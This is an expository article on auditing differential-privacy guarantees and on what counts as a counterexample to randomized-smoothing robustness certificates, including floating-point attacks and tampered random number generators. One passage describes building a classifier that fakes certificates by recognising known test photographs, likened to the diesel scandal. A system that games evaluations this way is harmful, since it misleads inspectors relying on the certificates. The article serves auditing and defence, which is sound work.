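The cause was a mistake in the code. Private training methods limit ("clip") the influence of each image on a training step, then add noise in proportion to that limit. This program averaged its error over batches of 4,096 images, so each image's contribution was already divided by 4,096 when the program clipped it. The code then also divided the limit by 4,096 when calculating the noise, making the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise.

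The audit refuted the guarantee for the program, but the mathematics of the method may still be correct. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers could fail in a similar way. If a programmer replaced its random trial numbers with a fixed list, an adversary could construct a composite number that passes every round, even though the theorem behind the test would still be true.

### Why the confirming runs must be new

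Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 candidate images, training 1,000 networks with each, and chose the one that gave the highest lower bound on ε. They then trained another 2,000 networks to choose the threshold of 2.64. They discarded all these networks and used new ones for the final test.

In the chatbot example, suppose the claim is true and every prompt has exactly a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer. A challenger submits 1,000 different prompts 100 times each, picks the one with the most dangerous answers, and applies the test to those same 100 answers instead of collecting new ones. Any one prompt has a 0.34% chance of producing five or more dangerous answers, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 97%, so the challenger would almost certainly reject a true claim.

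The challenger can fix this by submitting the chosen prompt another 100 times and counting only the new answers, which brings the chance of a false refutation back to 0.34%. Alternatively, the challenger can keep the original answers and divide the error level by the number of prompts tried, a method called the Bonferroni correction. For an overall error level of 1%, the challenger then has to test each prompt at a level of one in 100,000, and needs eight dangerous answers out of 100 to reject the claim. On a prompt with a true probability of 10%, the corrected test rejects the claim 79% of the time, compared with 98% for the test on new answers.

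Auditors of differential privacy have often skipped this step when choosing the attack's threshold. They tried many thresholds on one set of results and reported the highest ε. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) simulated this practice on a mechanism with a known privacy level. More data made the problem worse. In one setting, 1.8% of the 95% lower bounds exceeded the true value, giving a false alarm, with 100 runs per dataset. This rose to 8.9% with 1,000 runs and 19.4% with 10,000.

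The mistake had gone unnoticed because most audits produce bounds far below the claimed ε, so an inflated bound rarely looks like a violation. Dorseuil and colleagues also repeated several earlier audits. One audit, designed by Nasr and colleagues, tested a program with a claimed ε of 1. The original method gave an average lower bound of 0.54, while the best valid method gave 0.04. Part of the difference arises because the valid methods are cautious, with false alarms in fewer than 0.5% of the simulations.

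The recommended default is to divide the results into five parts, choose the threshold on one part, and calculate the bound from the other four. The auditor does this for each part in turn, using a fifth of the total error level each time, and reports the highest bound. The auditor must also choose the correction method in advance, because picking the best of several valid bounds is another form of selection.

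Choosing a test on one set of runs and applying it to another can take only a few hundred runs. D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026), in *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, audited PrivDPR, a program that publishes an artificial version of a network, such as a social network, in place of the real one. Its claimed ε of 0.1 was supposed to protect all the connections of any one member. The auditors made pairs of networks by removing most or all of one well-connected member's links. For each pair, they used 200 trials to choose a test and 200 new ones to apply it. Counting the links in the published network was enough to refute the claim on all six pairs, two of which came from real online networks.

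Each of those six results has 99% confidence, but D'Silva and colleagues do not claim 99% for all their tests together. They also tried other measurements, so a single violation could have been a false alarm. Six violations out of six with the same measurement are very hard to explain as false alarms.

### Audits with fewer runs

Even 1,000 training runs are far too many for a large model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) introduced a method that needs only one. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 extra records, called canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included.

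Before training, each canary is equally likely to be included in the training data or left out. If δ is zero, seeing the trained model can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so a guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or about 55% for an ε of 0.21. If 600 of 1,000 guesses are right, the auditor can reject the claim, because the chance of getting at least that many right if it were true is at most about 0.1%. This 0.1% limit holds even though all the guesses concern the same model and are therefore correlated.

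The auditor may skip canaries it is unsure about, but has to fix the number of guesses beforehand. Dorseuil and colleagues found that the original one-run method chose this number after seeing the results. Correcting this reduced the method's lower bound on ε by 34% when the claimed ε was 1.

Later work has tried to get tighter bounds from a single run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used a stronger attack, which raised the lower bound by up to three times on image classifiers. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, report bounds close to the true ε for (ε, δ) guarantees, which earlier one-run methods had not achieved. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, point out that a yes-or-no guess discards information, and instead add up the signal strength from every canary.

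Another way to save runs is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, do this with a betting score. One of their test programs calculated an average by dividing by the exact number of records instead of a noisy count. An earlier test with a fixed sample missed this violation even with 500,000 outputs. The betting test found it after 192 on average, for a claimed ε of 0.01. Early stopping explains only part of this improvement, because González and colleagues also proved a tighter limit on how different the outputs of a private program can be. Their method works poorly when ε is above about 0.6.

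Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, test a more detailed claim, which sets a minimum false negative rate for each false positive rate. On similar programs with a small ε, they needed about 10–25% as many outputs as González and colleagues.

An auditor who can see inside the program can find some violations without statistics. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a program on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise. They then run it on a neighbouring dataset but force those steps to return the recorded outputs. Everything else in the program should now be identical, so any difference means that private data has bypassed the noise.

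The same two runs also show whether the program adds too little noise. In one example, the program doubles the number of records before adding noise, but sets the noise as if one person could change the result by only 1. Datasets of three and four records give 6 and 8, a difference of 2, so this pair disproves the assumption. Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries, although they stopped at the first bug in each implementation they audited. This kind of audit also locates the bug, whereas an attack on the final output shows only that a bug exists.

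### When an audit finds no violation

An audit that finds no violation doesn't show the guarantee is true. The challenger may have picked the wrong pair of datasets or the wrong attack, or used too few runs. In the PrivDPR audit, counting all the links in the published network exposed a violation on one of the real networks, but counting only the links of its best-connected member did not. González and colleagues ran 20 tests on a program they knew to be faulty, with a claimed ε of 0.1 and up to 5,000 outputs per test, and detected the violation in only one.

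The number of runs also limits the size of the ε that an audit can refute. Suppose an attack guesses correctly in all 200 runs on each dataset. At 99% confidence, this shows only that ε is above about 3.6, so an audit of that size could not refute a claimed ε of 8 even if the program provided no privacy.

An audit can miss a violation if it tests a different calculation from the one real programs use. Several audits of DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, had found no violations. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) noticed that these audits examined the noisy sum of the records' contributions at each step, while many real programs then divide that sum by the batch size. After the division, the amount of noise can depend on the number of records, which gives an attacker more information. They audited single training steps of four implementations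 with the division included, using small datasets, and all four leaked more than the guarantee calculated for the sum allows.

Gilbert and McMillan prove that some guarantees can't be verified by running the program. If δ is zero, an output that is possible with one dataset and impossible with a neighbouring one violates the guarantee for every ε. But that output could be so rare that it never appears in the test, however many runs the tester plans.

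They also prove that verifying a privacy guarantee takes at least as many runs as breaking it. If a certain number of runs is enough to distinguish private programs from clearly non-private ones, it is also enough to tell apart some pair of neighbouring datasets under any clearly non-private program. A strong guarantee is meant to make telling datasets apart very difficult, so verifying the guarantee is also very difficult. Even if the tester accepts a weaker guarantee that may fail for a few unlikely datasets, verification without any information about the program takes about 1/δ² runs on each dataset. For the δ of 10⁻⁵ claimed for Backpropagation Clipping, that is 10 billion runs.

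## What would be a counterexample to a randomized-smoothing certificate?

A randomized-smoothing certificate guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer to every input within a certain distance of a given one, so a single input within that distance that gets a different answer refutes it. But the classifier's answer is the one an underlying model gives most often when random noise is added to the input, and we can only estimate this by sampling. The program that issues the certificates also has a small probability of issuing a false one.

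### The smoothed classifier

Attackers can often change a neural network's answer by altering an image so slightly that people don't notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, show how to turn any classifier, which they call the base classifier, into one with a provable limit on such attacks. The new, smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose when random noise is added to the image.

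The noise is Gaussian, which means that every pixel value gets its own random shift from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If f is the base classifier and g the smoothed one, then

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is greatest,

where ε is the noise. Call the winning class A and its true share of the votes p_A. The central theorem is that no change to x smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

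can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, provided that p_A is above one half. The inverse normal function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could take one value from black to full brightness, or shift 1,000 values by about 3% each.

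The proof uses the worst base classifier that is consistent with p_A. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, so an attacker who changes the image moves the cloud. This does the most damage if the copies not classified as A lie as far as possible in the direction of the move, because those copies become more common by the largest factor. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, with A on the near side and another class on the far side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best possible hypothesis test, makes this argument precise.

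For A to have a share of p_A, this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. After a move of length d towards it, A's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

which stays above one half until d reaches the boundary. If A starts with 97.7% of the votes, the boundary is 2σ away. A move of length σ leaves A with at least 84%, and a move of 2σ could reduce its share to 50%.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the base classifier works, except that each vote does not depend on earlier ones. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a program that answers 0 the first million times and 1 from then on. The program could get a large certificate for class 0 before the switch.

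### CERTIFY and PREDICT

Measuring p_A exactly would take infinitely many votes, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a program called CERTIFY. It first takes 100 votes and picks the most common class as its candidate. It then takes 100,000 new votes and uses the Clopper–Pearson formula to calculate a lower bound, with 99.9% confidence, on the candidate's true share. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY issues a certificate for the candidate, using the bound in place of p_A to calculate the radius. Otherwise it abstains. The second set has to be new because the first 100 votes are biased towards the class they selected.

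| Votes for the candidate out of 100,000 | Lower bound on its true share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49.5% | None (CERTIFY abstains) |
| 60,000 | 59.5% | 0.24σ |
| 90,000 | 89.7% | 1.26σ |
| 99,000 | 98.9% | 2.29σ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ |

The last row is the best possible case. If all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. CERTIFY can't issue a larger radius with this number of votes, even if the base classifier gives the same answer to every possible image. A radius of 4σ requires at least 218,000 votes, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

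Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard image dataset, took 110 seconds. For everyday use, Cohen and colleagues offer a faster program called PREDICT, which returns a class without a radius. It abstains unless the leading class is far enough ahead of the second. With 100 votes split between two classes and an error level of 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per photograph with 100 votes and abstained on 12% of them. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on 1%.

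In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to perceptual hashes, the compact fingerprints that online platforms use to recognise new uploads of a known image. Their two classes are "match" and "no match", and a certificate for a match covers every sufficiently small change to the uploaded image. They take 100 votes to pick the class and 5,000 to bound its share, again with an error of 0.001.

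With their σ of 0.1, the largest radius that 5,000 votes can give is 0.2993. That was the average radius for seven of the eight hashing systems they tested. For those seven, the votes must therefore have been unanimous on nearly every input, and more votes would have given larger radii.

### What the 0.001 means

The certification error, here 0.001, is the maximum probability that a run of CERTIFY on a given image issues a false certificate. The image, the base classifier and the true share p_A are fixed, so the only randomness is in the noise that CERTIFY draws. A false certificate can arise only if the base classifier returns the candidate class on so many of the noisy samples that the lower bound exceeds the candidate's true share.

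The certification error of 0.001 is neither the probability that an attack succeeds nor the share of surrounding images that are unsafe. If a certificate is true, no change to the image within the radius can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. If it is false, at least one such change alters the answer every time it is used, and there may be few or many changes that do this.

An issued certificate is either true or false. As with any confidence level, the probability describes how often the procedure issues false certificates. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) nevertheless call the certificate itself probabilistic in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*.

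For images whose true share is above 0.99993, the probability of a false certificate is zero, because even 100,000 unanimous votes can't produce a lower bound above that share. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) proposes a randomised version of the Clopper–Pearson formula that removes this excess caution and gives larger radii.

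### Failures that don't refute a certificate

Suppose CERTIFY has certified the label "stop sign" for a photograph, with a radius of 1. A challenger changes the photograph by 0.5, and the base classifier now labels it "speed limit". This doesn't refute the certificate, which covers only the smoothed classifier. A vote for "speed limit" on a noisy copy doesn't refute it either. In the table above, CERTIFY issued a radius of 2.29σ despite 1,000 votes against the candidate label.

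The challenger might also make PREDICT abstain. Cohen and colleagues explain that a change slightly smaller than the radius can do this by lowering the certified class's share to just above one half. With a 51% to 49% split between two classes and 100 votes, PREDICT abstains more than 99% of the time. Abstaining could be a serious problem for a self-driving car, but it doesn't contradict the certificate, because the smoothed classifier's answer is still "stop sign".

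A certificate can be true even when PREDICT returns a wrong answer. PREDICT needs 67 of 100 votes to return a class. When the votes are expected to split almost evenly between two classes, the less likely class gets 67 or more about once in 2,300 runs. A challenger who submitted such an image a million times would collect over 400 wrong answers. PREDICT's guarantee allows this, since it limits the probability of a wrong class to 0.001 per run.

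A change larger than the certified radius is not a counterexample either. If the base classifier has a single flat boundary and the exact vote share is known, the answer changes just outside the radius. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, the answer is the same at every distance, but the theorem gives a radius close to zero. The radius is therefore a guaranteed minimum and may be a poor estimate of how large a successful attack has to be. Sun and colleagues attacked their hashing systems with changes of size 40, 90 and 180, all more than 130 times the certified radius. At size 180, attackers who knew the defence evaded it about 31% of the time, without contradicting any certificate.

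The certified label may also be wrong. If the smoothed classifier labels the stop sign "speed limit" at every point within the radius, a certificate for "speed limit" is still true.

### A point inside the radius

A counterexample to a certificate for class A is a point less than R from the original image where the smoothed classifier's answer is not A. With only two classes, A's true share of the votes there must be below one half. The challenger may search for such a point in any way, even with full knowledge of the network and of the noise that CERTIFY used, because the certificate covers every point within the radius.

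The challenger must then show that A really loses there. A bare majority against A in a sample isn't enough, because even if A's true share is 50.1%, it gets fewer than half of 1,000 votes about 46% of the time. The challenger therefore needs enough votes for an upper confidence bound on A's share to fall below one half. The table shows roughly how many votes give a 99% chance of success at an error level of 0.1%.

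| A's true share at the point | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 720 |
| 46% | 4,600 |
| 49% | 73,000 |
| 49.9% | 7.3 million |

These votes must use fresh noise, because an attack program usually picks a point where A loses on the noise samples the program has already tried.

With three or more classes, A can win with less than half the votes. If A has 45% of the votes at some point within the radius, B has 30% and C has 25%, the smoothed classifier still returns A there, and the certificate may be true. But CERTIFY's lower bound must have been too high, because if it were correct, then by the theorem A would have more than half the votes at every point within the radius. To refute the certificate itself, the challenger has to show that some other class gets more votes than A at a point within the radius.

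An auditor could also check the lower bound at the original image by taking, say, ten million new votes. If A's share is below the bound, the certificate is no longer justified, but it might still be true because the radius formula assumes the worst possible base classifier.

### Bad luck or a broken procedure?

A certificate that is false only through bad luck in sampling usually overstates the radius only slightly. Suppose A's true share at the original image is 99%, which justifies a radius of 2.33σ. Even if the votes favoured A to a degree seen once in a million runs, the lower bound would be about 99.05% and the radius 2.35σ. The theorem still rules out counterexamples within 2.33σ, so one could exist only between 2.33σ and 2.35σ from the image. A's share there would be at least 49%, and proving a counterexample would take more than 100,000 votes. The error can be larger when all the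 votes are for A, but a one-in-a-million run would still overstate the radius by only about 5%.

A counterexample deep inside the radius is much stronger evidence. Suppose all 100,000 votes were for A, but a challenger finds a point at half the certified radius where A gets less than half the votes. By the theorem, A's true share at the original image is then at most 97.2%. With that share, the probability of 100,000 unanimous votes for A is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

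Nobody could find such an accident by searching through any number of certificates, so this one counterexample would refute the procedure as well as the certificate. Its cause would have to be a bug or a false assumption. Voráček and Hein constructed certificates that fail this way by exploiting rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

### False certificates in a batch

One slightly false certificate doesn't refute the procedure, but too many of them would. Cohen and colleagues ran CERTIFY on 500 ImageNet photographs. If each run has its own noise, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5.

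| False certificates in 500 independent runs | Greatest probability if the error is at most 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 39% |
| 2 or more | 9% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% |
| 4 or more | 0.2% |

At an error level of 1%, four false certificates would refute the claimed 0.001, but three would not.

The challenger's tests can also produce false alarms, so with 500 images it would be safer to test each certificate at an error level of one in a million, which takes more votes.

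The 0.001 applies to all runs, including those in which CERTIFY abstains. Suppose someone submits 100,000 images on which the votes are split almost exactly evenly between two classes. CERTIFY abstains on about 99,900 of them and issues about 100 certificates, all of which could be false. This would not contradict the guarantee, so a challenger has to know the total number of runs.

Cohen and colleagues give a formula that accounts for false certificates in results for a whole set of images. For 49% of their 500 photographs, CERTIFY gave the correct class and a radius of at least 0.5. The formula lowers this figure to about 48% at 99.9% confidence. They consider the difference negligible.

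An auditor can also test CERTIFY by running it repeatedly on a single image, because the 0.001 limit on the probability of error applies separately to every image and base classifier. A base classifier with one flat boundary is convenient because smoothing doesn't change its answers and the auditor can calculate the true distance to the boundary. If 19 or more of 10,000 runs return a radius greater than that distance, the auditor can reject the claimed limit at the 1% significance level. This test would expose faulty sampling but could miss a problem that arises only with a real network.

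Some applications need all the certificates in a batch to be true at once. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that label every pixel of an image, where each pixel's label needs its own certificate. One of its solutions is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error probability among the certificates. With a total of 0.1%, each of 500 certificates would be allowed an error probability of two in a million. The largest radius that 100,000 votes can give would then fall from 3.81σ to 3.65σ, and a single false certificate would be enough to reject the procedure at the 0.1% level.

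### Reused noise and chosen images

The probabilities for 500 runs assume that errors on different images are independent. The errors may be dependent if CERTIFY uses the same noise for every image, for example because it restarts its random number generator from the same seed. Noise that favours the candidate on one image may then favour it on similar images too.

The expected number of false certificates is still at most 0.5, but they can occur together. In an extreme case, all 500 are false with probability 0.1%, and none are false otherwise. Without assuming independence, the probability of four or more false certificates could be as high as 12.5%, so finding four would no longer refute the procedure. A challenger would have to repeat the whole batch several times with new noise. The Bonferroni correction remains valid because it doesn't require independence.

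Reused noise causes a worse problem if someone can see it before choosing the images. Suppose a developer knows the noise samples and tries them on a million images, each with a 0.1% chance of getting a false certificate. About 1,000 images will get one. If the developer submits only those images, every certificate will be false even though CERTIFY has done each calculation correctly. The guarantee therefore requires CERTIFY to draw its noise after the image is fixed.

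Running CERTIFY repeatedly on one image and keeping the largest radius has a similar effect. An honest user can make the same mistake. Voráček describes someone who finds that 100,000 votes aren't quite enough and wants to draw more. The first test has already used up the permitted error of 0.001, so a second test would push the total above that limit.

Voráček's solution is a confidence sequence, a series of anytime-valid bounds. In one version, the program recalculates the bound whenever the number of votes reaches a power of two, 2ᵏ, and allows that calculation an error of

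0.001/(k(k + 1)).

These errors never add up to more than 0.001, however long the voting continues, but the certified radius is slightly smaller. After 131,072 unanimous votes, this method certifies a radius of 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ for a test that fixed the number of votes in advance.

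## Have randomized-smoothing certificates been refuted in practice?

Yes, researchers have refuted some certificates by finding inputs inside the certified radius that the smoothed classifier labels differently from the original input. In every clear case, either the computation violated an assumption of the smoothing theorem or the developers applied the theorem to something it doesn't cover. None of these cases came from the sampling errors that the procedure permits in up to 0.1% of runs. However, one earlier set of reported counterexamples may have consisted largely of the attackers' own sampling errors.

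### The disputed counterexamples

Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, but the proofs behind robustness certificates assume exact arithmetic. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) searched for inputs for which rounding makes a certificate false. Its attack on randomized smoothing used 2,115 test images and a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

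For each image, they found a change that fooled the base classifier and made 1,000 variants of it that differed only in the last few stored digits. They then ran the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote, on each variant. They counted the attack as a success if any variant within the certified radius got a different answer from the original image.

| Noise level σ | Successes with 100 votes | Successes with 10,000 votes |
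|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 2,111 certified images (0.24%) | 1 of 2,115 (0.05%) |
| 3 | 182 of 2,066 (8.81%) | 8 of 2,113 (0.38%) |
| 5 | 273 of 1,606 (17.00%) | 54 of 2,109 (2.56%) |
| 7 | 220 of 1,042 (21.11%) | 99 of 2,066 (4.79%) |

With a certification error of 0.1%, the procedure should issue at most about two false certificates for 2,115 images. The 220 successes in the last row would easily refute it if they were real.

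Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result and suggested two reasons. The attack relied on bare majorities, which don't establish the smoothed classifier's true answer. It also evaluated the classifier many times, which made a wrong answer by chance more likely.

Suppose the certified digit has a true vote share of 60% at the attacked point, so the certificate holds there. A sample of 100 votes still gives the other digit a majority about 1.7% of the time. The 1,000 variants are practically the same point, so testing them all amounts to repeating the vote 1,000 times. The chance of at least one wrong result is then more than 99.9999%.

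True certificates could easily fail such a test. Suppose the certified digit gets 70 of 100 votes at the original image, which is also its true share. CERTIFY then uses a lower bound of about 54%, which gives a radius of 0.11σ. If the base classifier has a flat boundary, the digit's true share at the edge of that radius is at least 66%. At 66%, a round of 100 votes gives the wrong result only about once in 3,200 times, but 1,000 rounds have a 27% chance of at least one wrong result.

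The fall from 21.11% to 4.79% also suggests sampling error, because more votes make a wrong majority less likely but don't reduce the rounding error in a radius. If the certified digit's true share is 65%, 1,000 tries with 100 votes each have about an even chance of producing a flip. With 10,000 votes each, the share has to be as low as 51.6% for the same chance. Some of the remaining 99 successes could still be genuine, but checking would require retesting each variant that flipped with enough fresh votes.

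Jin and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem by listing as a limitation that they did not study how their success rate relates to the probability that a smoothing certificate is sound.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, propose a definition that would avoid the dispute. Since a classifier that samples its votes answers almost at random near the boundary, they give each adversarial example a probability that the sampled classifier's answer there differs from the answer an ideal classifier, with infinitely many votes, gives on the original image. In the example with a 60% share, that probability is 1.7%. An attacker who wants a probability above 50% must go beyond the ideal classifier's boundary, and so beyond any true certified radius. When Maho and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers on 200 photographs, the successful changes were at least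 30 times larger than the certified radii.

### Certificates that involve no sampling

The dispute doesn't affect the attacks by Jin and colleagues on deterministic certificates, which involve no votes. The simplest of these covers a linear classifier, which multiplies the input x by a list of weights w, adds a constant b and checks whether the result is positive. The distance from x to the boundary is exactly

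R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

so no smaller change can alter the answer. But the computer rounds at every step, and the result can be slightly too large. In one case, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, and a change of size 333.6087764918924 turned a "1" into a "0".

The computer also rounds when it measures the size of the change, so Jin and colleagues used two standards of success. The weak standard accepts the computed size, while the strong one requires a guaranteed upper limit on the true size to be within the radius. They trained 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of digits. The attack succeeded on up to 23% of images by the weak standard, depending on the pair, but it met the strong standard for only 11 of the 45 pairs, and on at most 0.16% of images. They used only the weak standard for neural networks. An exact solver wrongly verified 1,531 of 9,671 attacked images on a normally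 trained network.

One such input refutes a claim that no change within the radius alters the answer, but an error in the thirteenth decimal place would rarely matter to a user. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows how such an error can be made to matter. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that calculates exactly but treats the network's calculations as exact too. On three normally trained networks, he found counterexamples only at radii of about two millionths or less, and no test image had a false certificate at the radii people normally use.

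Murray then altered the network that reads handwritten digits by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and making the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel out, but on a computer, rounding the large numbers removes the small digits that carry the signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the normal radius. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates on pictures of clothing and 370 on colour photographs, and the search could have missed others.

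### A classifier that recognises its own test point

Voráček and Hein built a much clearer counterexample for randomized smoothing. Its input is a single number, and the certified point is a = 210/255 (about 0.82). The base classifier subtracts a from its input, adds a back, and returns 1 if the result equals the input and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, it would always return 1.

On a computer, the answer depends on whether the noise was added to a or to zero. Suppose the computer keeps only three significant digits, a = 8.20, and the noise is 0.123. The noisy copy of a is 8.323, which the computer stores as 8.32. Subtracting 8.20 gives 0.12, and adding it back gives 8.32 again, so the answer is 1. The noisy copy of zero is 0.123. Subtracting 8.20 gives −8.077, which the computer stores as −8.08. Adding 8.20 back gives 0.12 instead of 0.123, so the answer is 0.

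Voráček and Hein used noise with σ = 0.5 and took 100,000 votes. At a, the share of votes for 1 was 1.0. A simple but cautious lower bound gave them a certified radius of 1.26, while the Clopper–Pearson formula gives 1.9. But at zero, which is 0.82 away and so within both radii, the share of votes for 1 was 0.46, so the smoothed classifier outputs 0.

Sampling error can't explain this result. With 100,000 votes, the standard error of a share near one half is about 0.0016, so 0.46 is 25 standard errors below one half. Bad luck can't explain the certificate at a either. If the theorem applied and the true share at zero were 46%, the share at a could be at most 94%, and the probability of all 100,000 votes agreeing would be less than one in 10²⁵⁰⁰.

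The theorem relies on the noisy copies of two nearby points overlapping, so that a base classifier often can't tell which point a copy came from. Rounding leaves traces of the original point in its noisy copies, and these traces accumulate across the values in an image. Voráček and Hein found that, for most pixel values, there is another value at most 2/255 away such that a noisy copy of the first has at most a 99% chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. If 1,536 of the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph are changed in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the altered photograph is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million.

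### Faking certificates on a known test set

They used this effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. For any photograph, they could build a base classifier that recognises its noisy copies by checking all 3,072 values. With σ = 1 and 100,000 votes, the certified radius is 3.81. But when they brightened 512 randomly chosen values by 1/255 each, a change of size less than 0.09, the share of votes for the certified class fell to 20% or less, when the theorem would have required more than 99.9%.

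They then combined 1,000 of these checks into one classifier. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two classes and stored 500 test photographs from each. If an input looks like a noisy copy of a stored photograph, the classifier returns the correct class. Otherwise, it uses the brightness of one value to decide. Its smoothed version is 100% accurate on the stored photographs, with a certified radius of 3. Yet for each class, a single change of size 1 or less produces a wrong answer on every stored photograph.

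This evidence is less direct than the one-number example because, to save time, Voráček and Hein checked the construction with only 100 noisy copies per photograph. When σ = 1, 100 votes can't certify a radius above 1.5. They calculate that a radius of 3 requires at least 99,900 successes in 100,000 votes, and estimate that the full run would take about a day on a 64-core machine.

A company that knew the test set could hide such a classifier in a product that used it only near the test photographs and used a normal neural network everywhere else. An inspector would see excellent certificates on the test set and normal behaviour on other images. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected laboratory tests and reduced their emissions. An inspector would defeat this version of the trick by choosing new photographs after the company had handed over the product,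 because the fake classifier has to store the images it recognises.

Voráček and Hein also offer a repair that works for any test set. Every noisy colour value that the base classifier receives is limited to a fixed set of levels, which removes the traces. The program calculates the probability of each level to high precision and draws the levels directly, using random whole numbers. It doesn't add Gaussian noise and then round, because the usual methods of generating that noise have rounding errors of their own. The only remaining assumption is that the program has a source of fair coin tosses.

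In the one-number example, the repaired method certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is consistent with the answer changing at 0.82. The repair makes almost no difference for normally trained networks. On 500 CIFAR-10 photographs with σ = 0.25, the share with a correct answer and a certified radius of at least 0.5 was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% without it. These tests gave no sign that rounding had produced false certificates for normally trained networks.

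If the program reuses the same noise for every image, the repair increases the time per image only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. Drawing new noise for each image, which keeps the errors on different images independent, increases it to 31.70 seconds.

### Bad random numbers

The theorem also assumes independent draws of Gaussian noise. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) considered an attacker who controls the random number generator. They modified a widely used generator so that the noise was no longer Gaussian, for example by making most of it positive, and ran the usual certification on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs.

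Dahiya and colleagues compared the radii with those from an untampered random number generator, for photographs where the predicted class was the same. The most effective version of the attack more than doubled the radius for 18% of these photographs, and in the most extreme case multiplied it by 81. The certificates were no longer justified, but some may still be true. Dahiya and colleagues did not search the inflated radii for inputs that change the predicted class.

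NIST's standard statistical tests for random number generators can miss this kind of manipulation. Subtler versions of the attack were hard to detect unless the tests used sequences of more than 100,000 bits, although NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for the three most sensitive tests. These versions still more than doubled the radius for 4–5% of the photographs. A user who suspects the generator can repeat the certification with random numbers from a trusted source.

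### Discarded votes

The most important recent case involves a network that nobody designed to fail. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu et al., 2025) tries to improve smoothing by discarding votes in which the base classifier has little confidence. It develops the method mainly for classifiers of graph nodes, such as accounts in a financial network, and extends it to images. It also presents a proof that certificates remain valid whatever rule decides which votes to discard.

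*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) identifies the error in the image version. The smoothing theorem limits how quickly a class's share of all the votes can change as the image changes, but Lai and colleagues had used its share of the votes that remained after filtering. If the filter discards nine out of ten votes and a class gets 90% of the rest, that class has only 9% of all the votes.

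In a simple example from Khilji and colleagues, the input is a number and the noise has σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which vote for class 0, and those above 1, which vote for class 1. At −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the example is symmetric around zero, so the answer changes there, only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues prove that, without further information about the filter, no share of the remaining votes below 100% guarantees any radius.

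They then looked for counterexamples on the image network that Lai and colleagues released. They picked 128 photographs by a fixed rule that did not depend on the network's answers, and 107 of these got a positive radius. For each of the 107, they searched for nearby images with a different answer and screened each candidate with 50,000 noisy copies. Twelve photographs had a candidate that passed.

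Unlike Jin and colleagues, they tested these further before counting them as successes. They drew 250,000 new noisy copies of each original photograph and another 250,000 of its altered version, and tested whether the winning class was really different. They divided a total error level of 0.1% among all the tests and bounds they might have needed for the 128 photographs. All 12 counterexamples passed.

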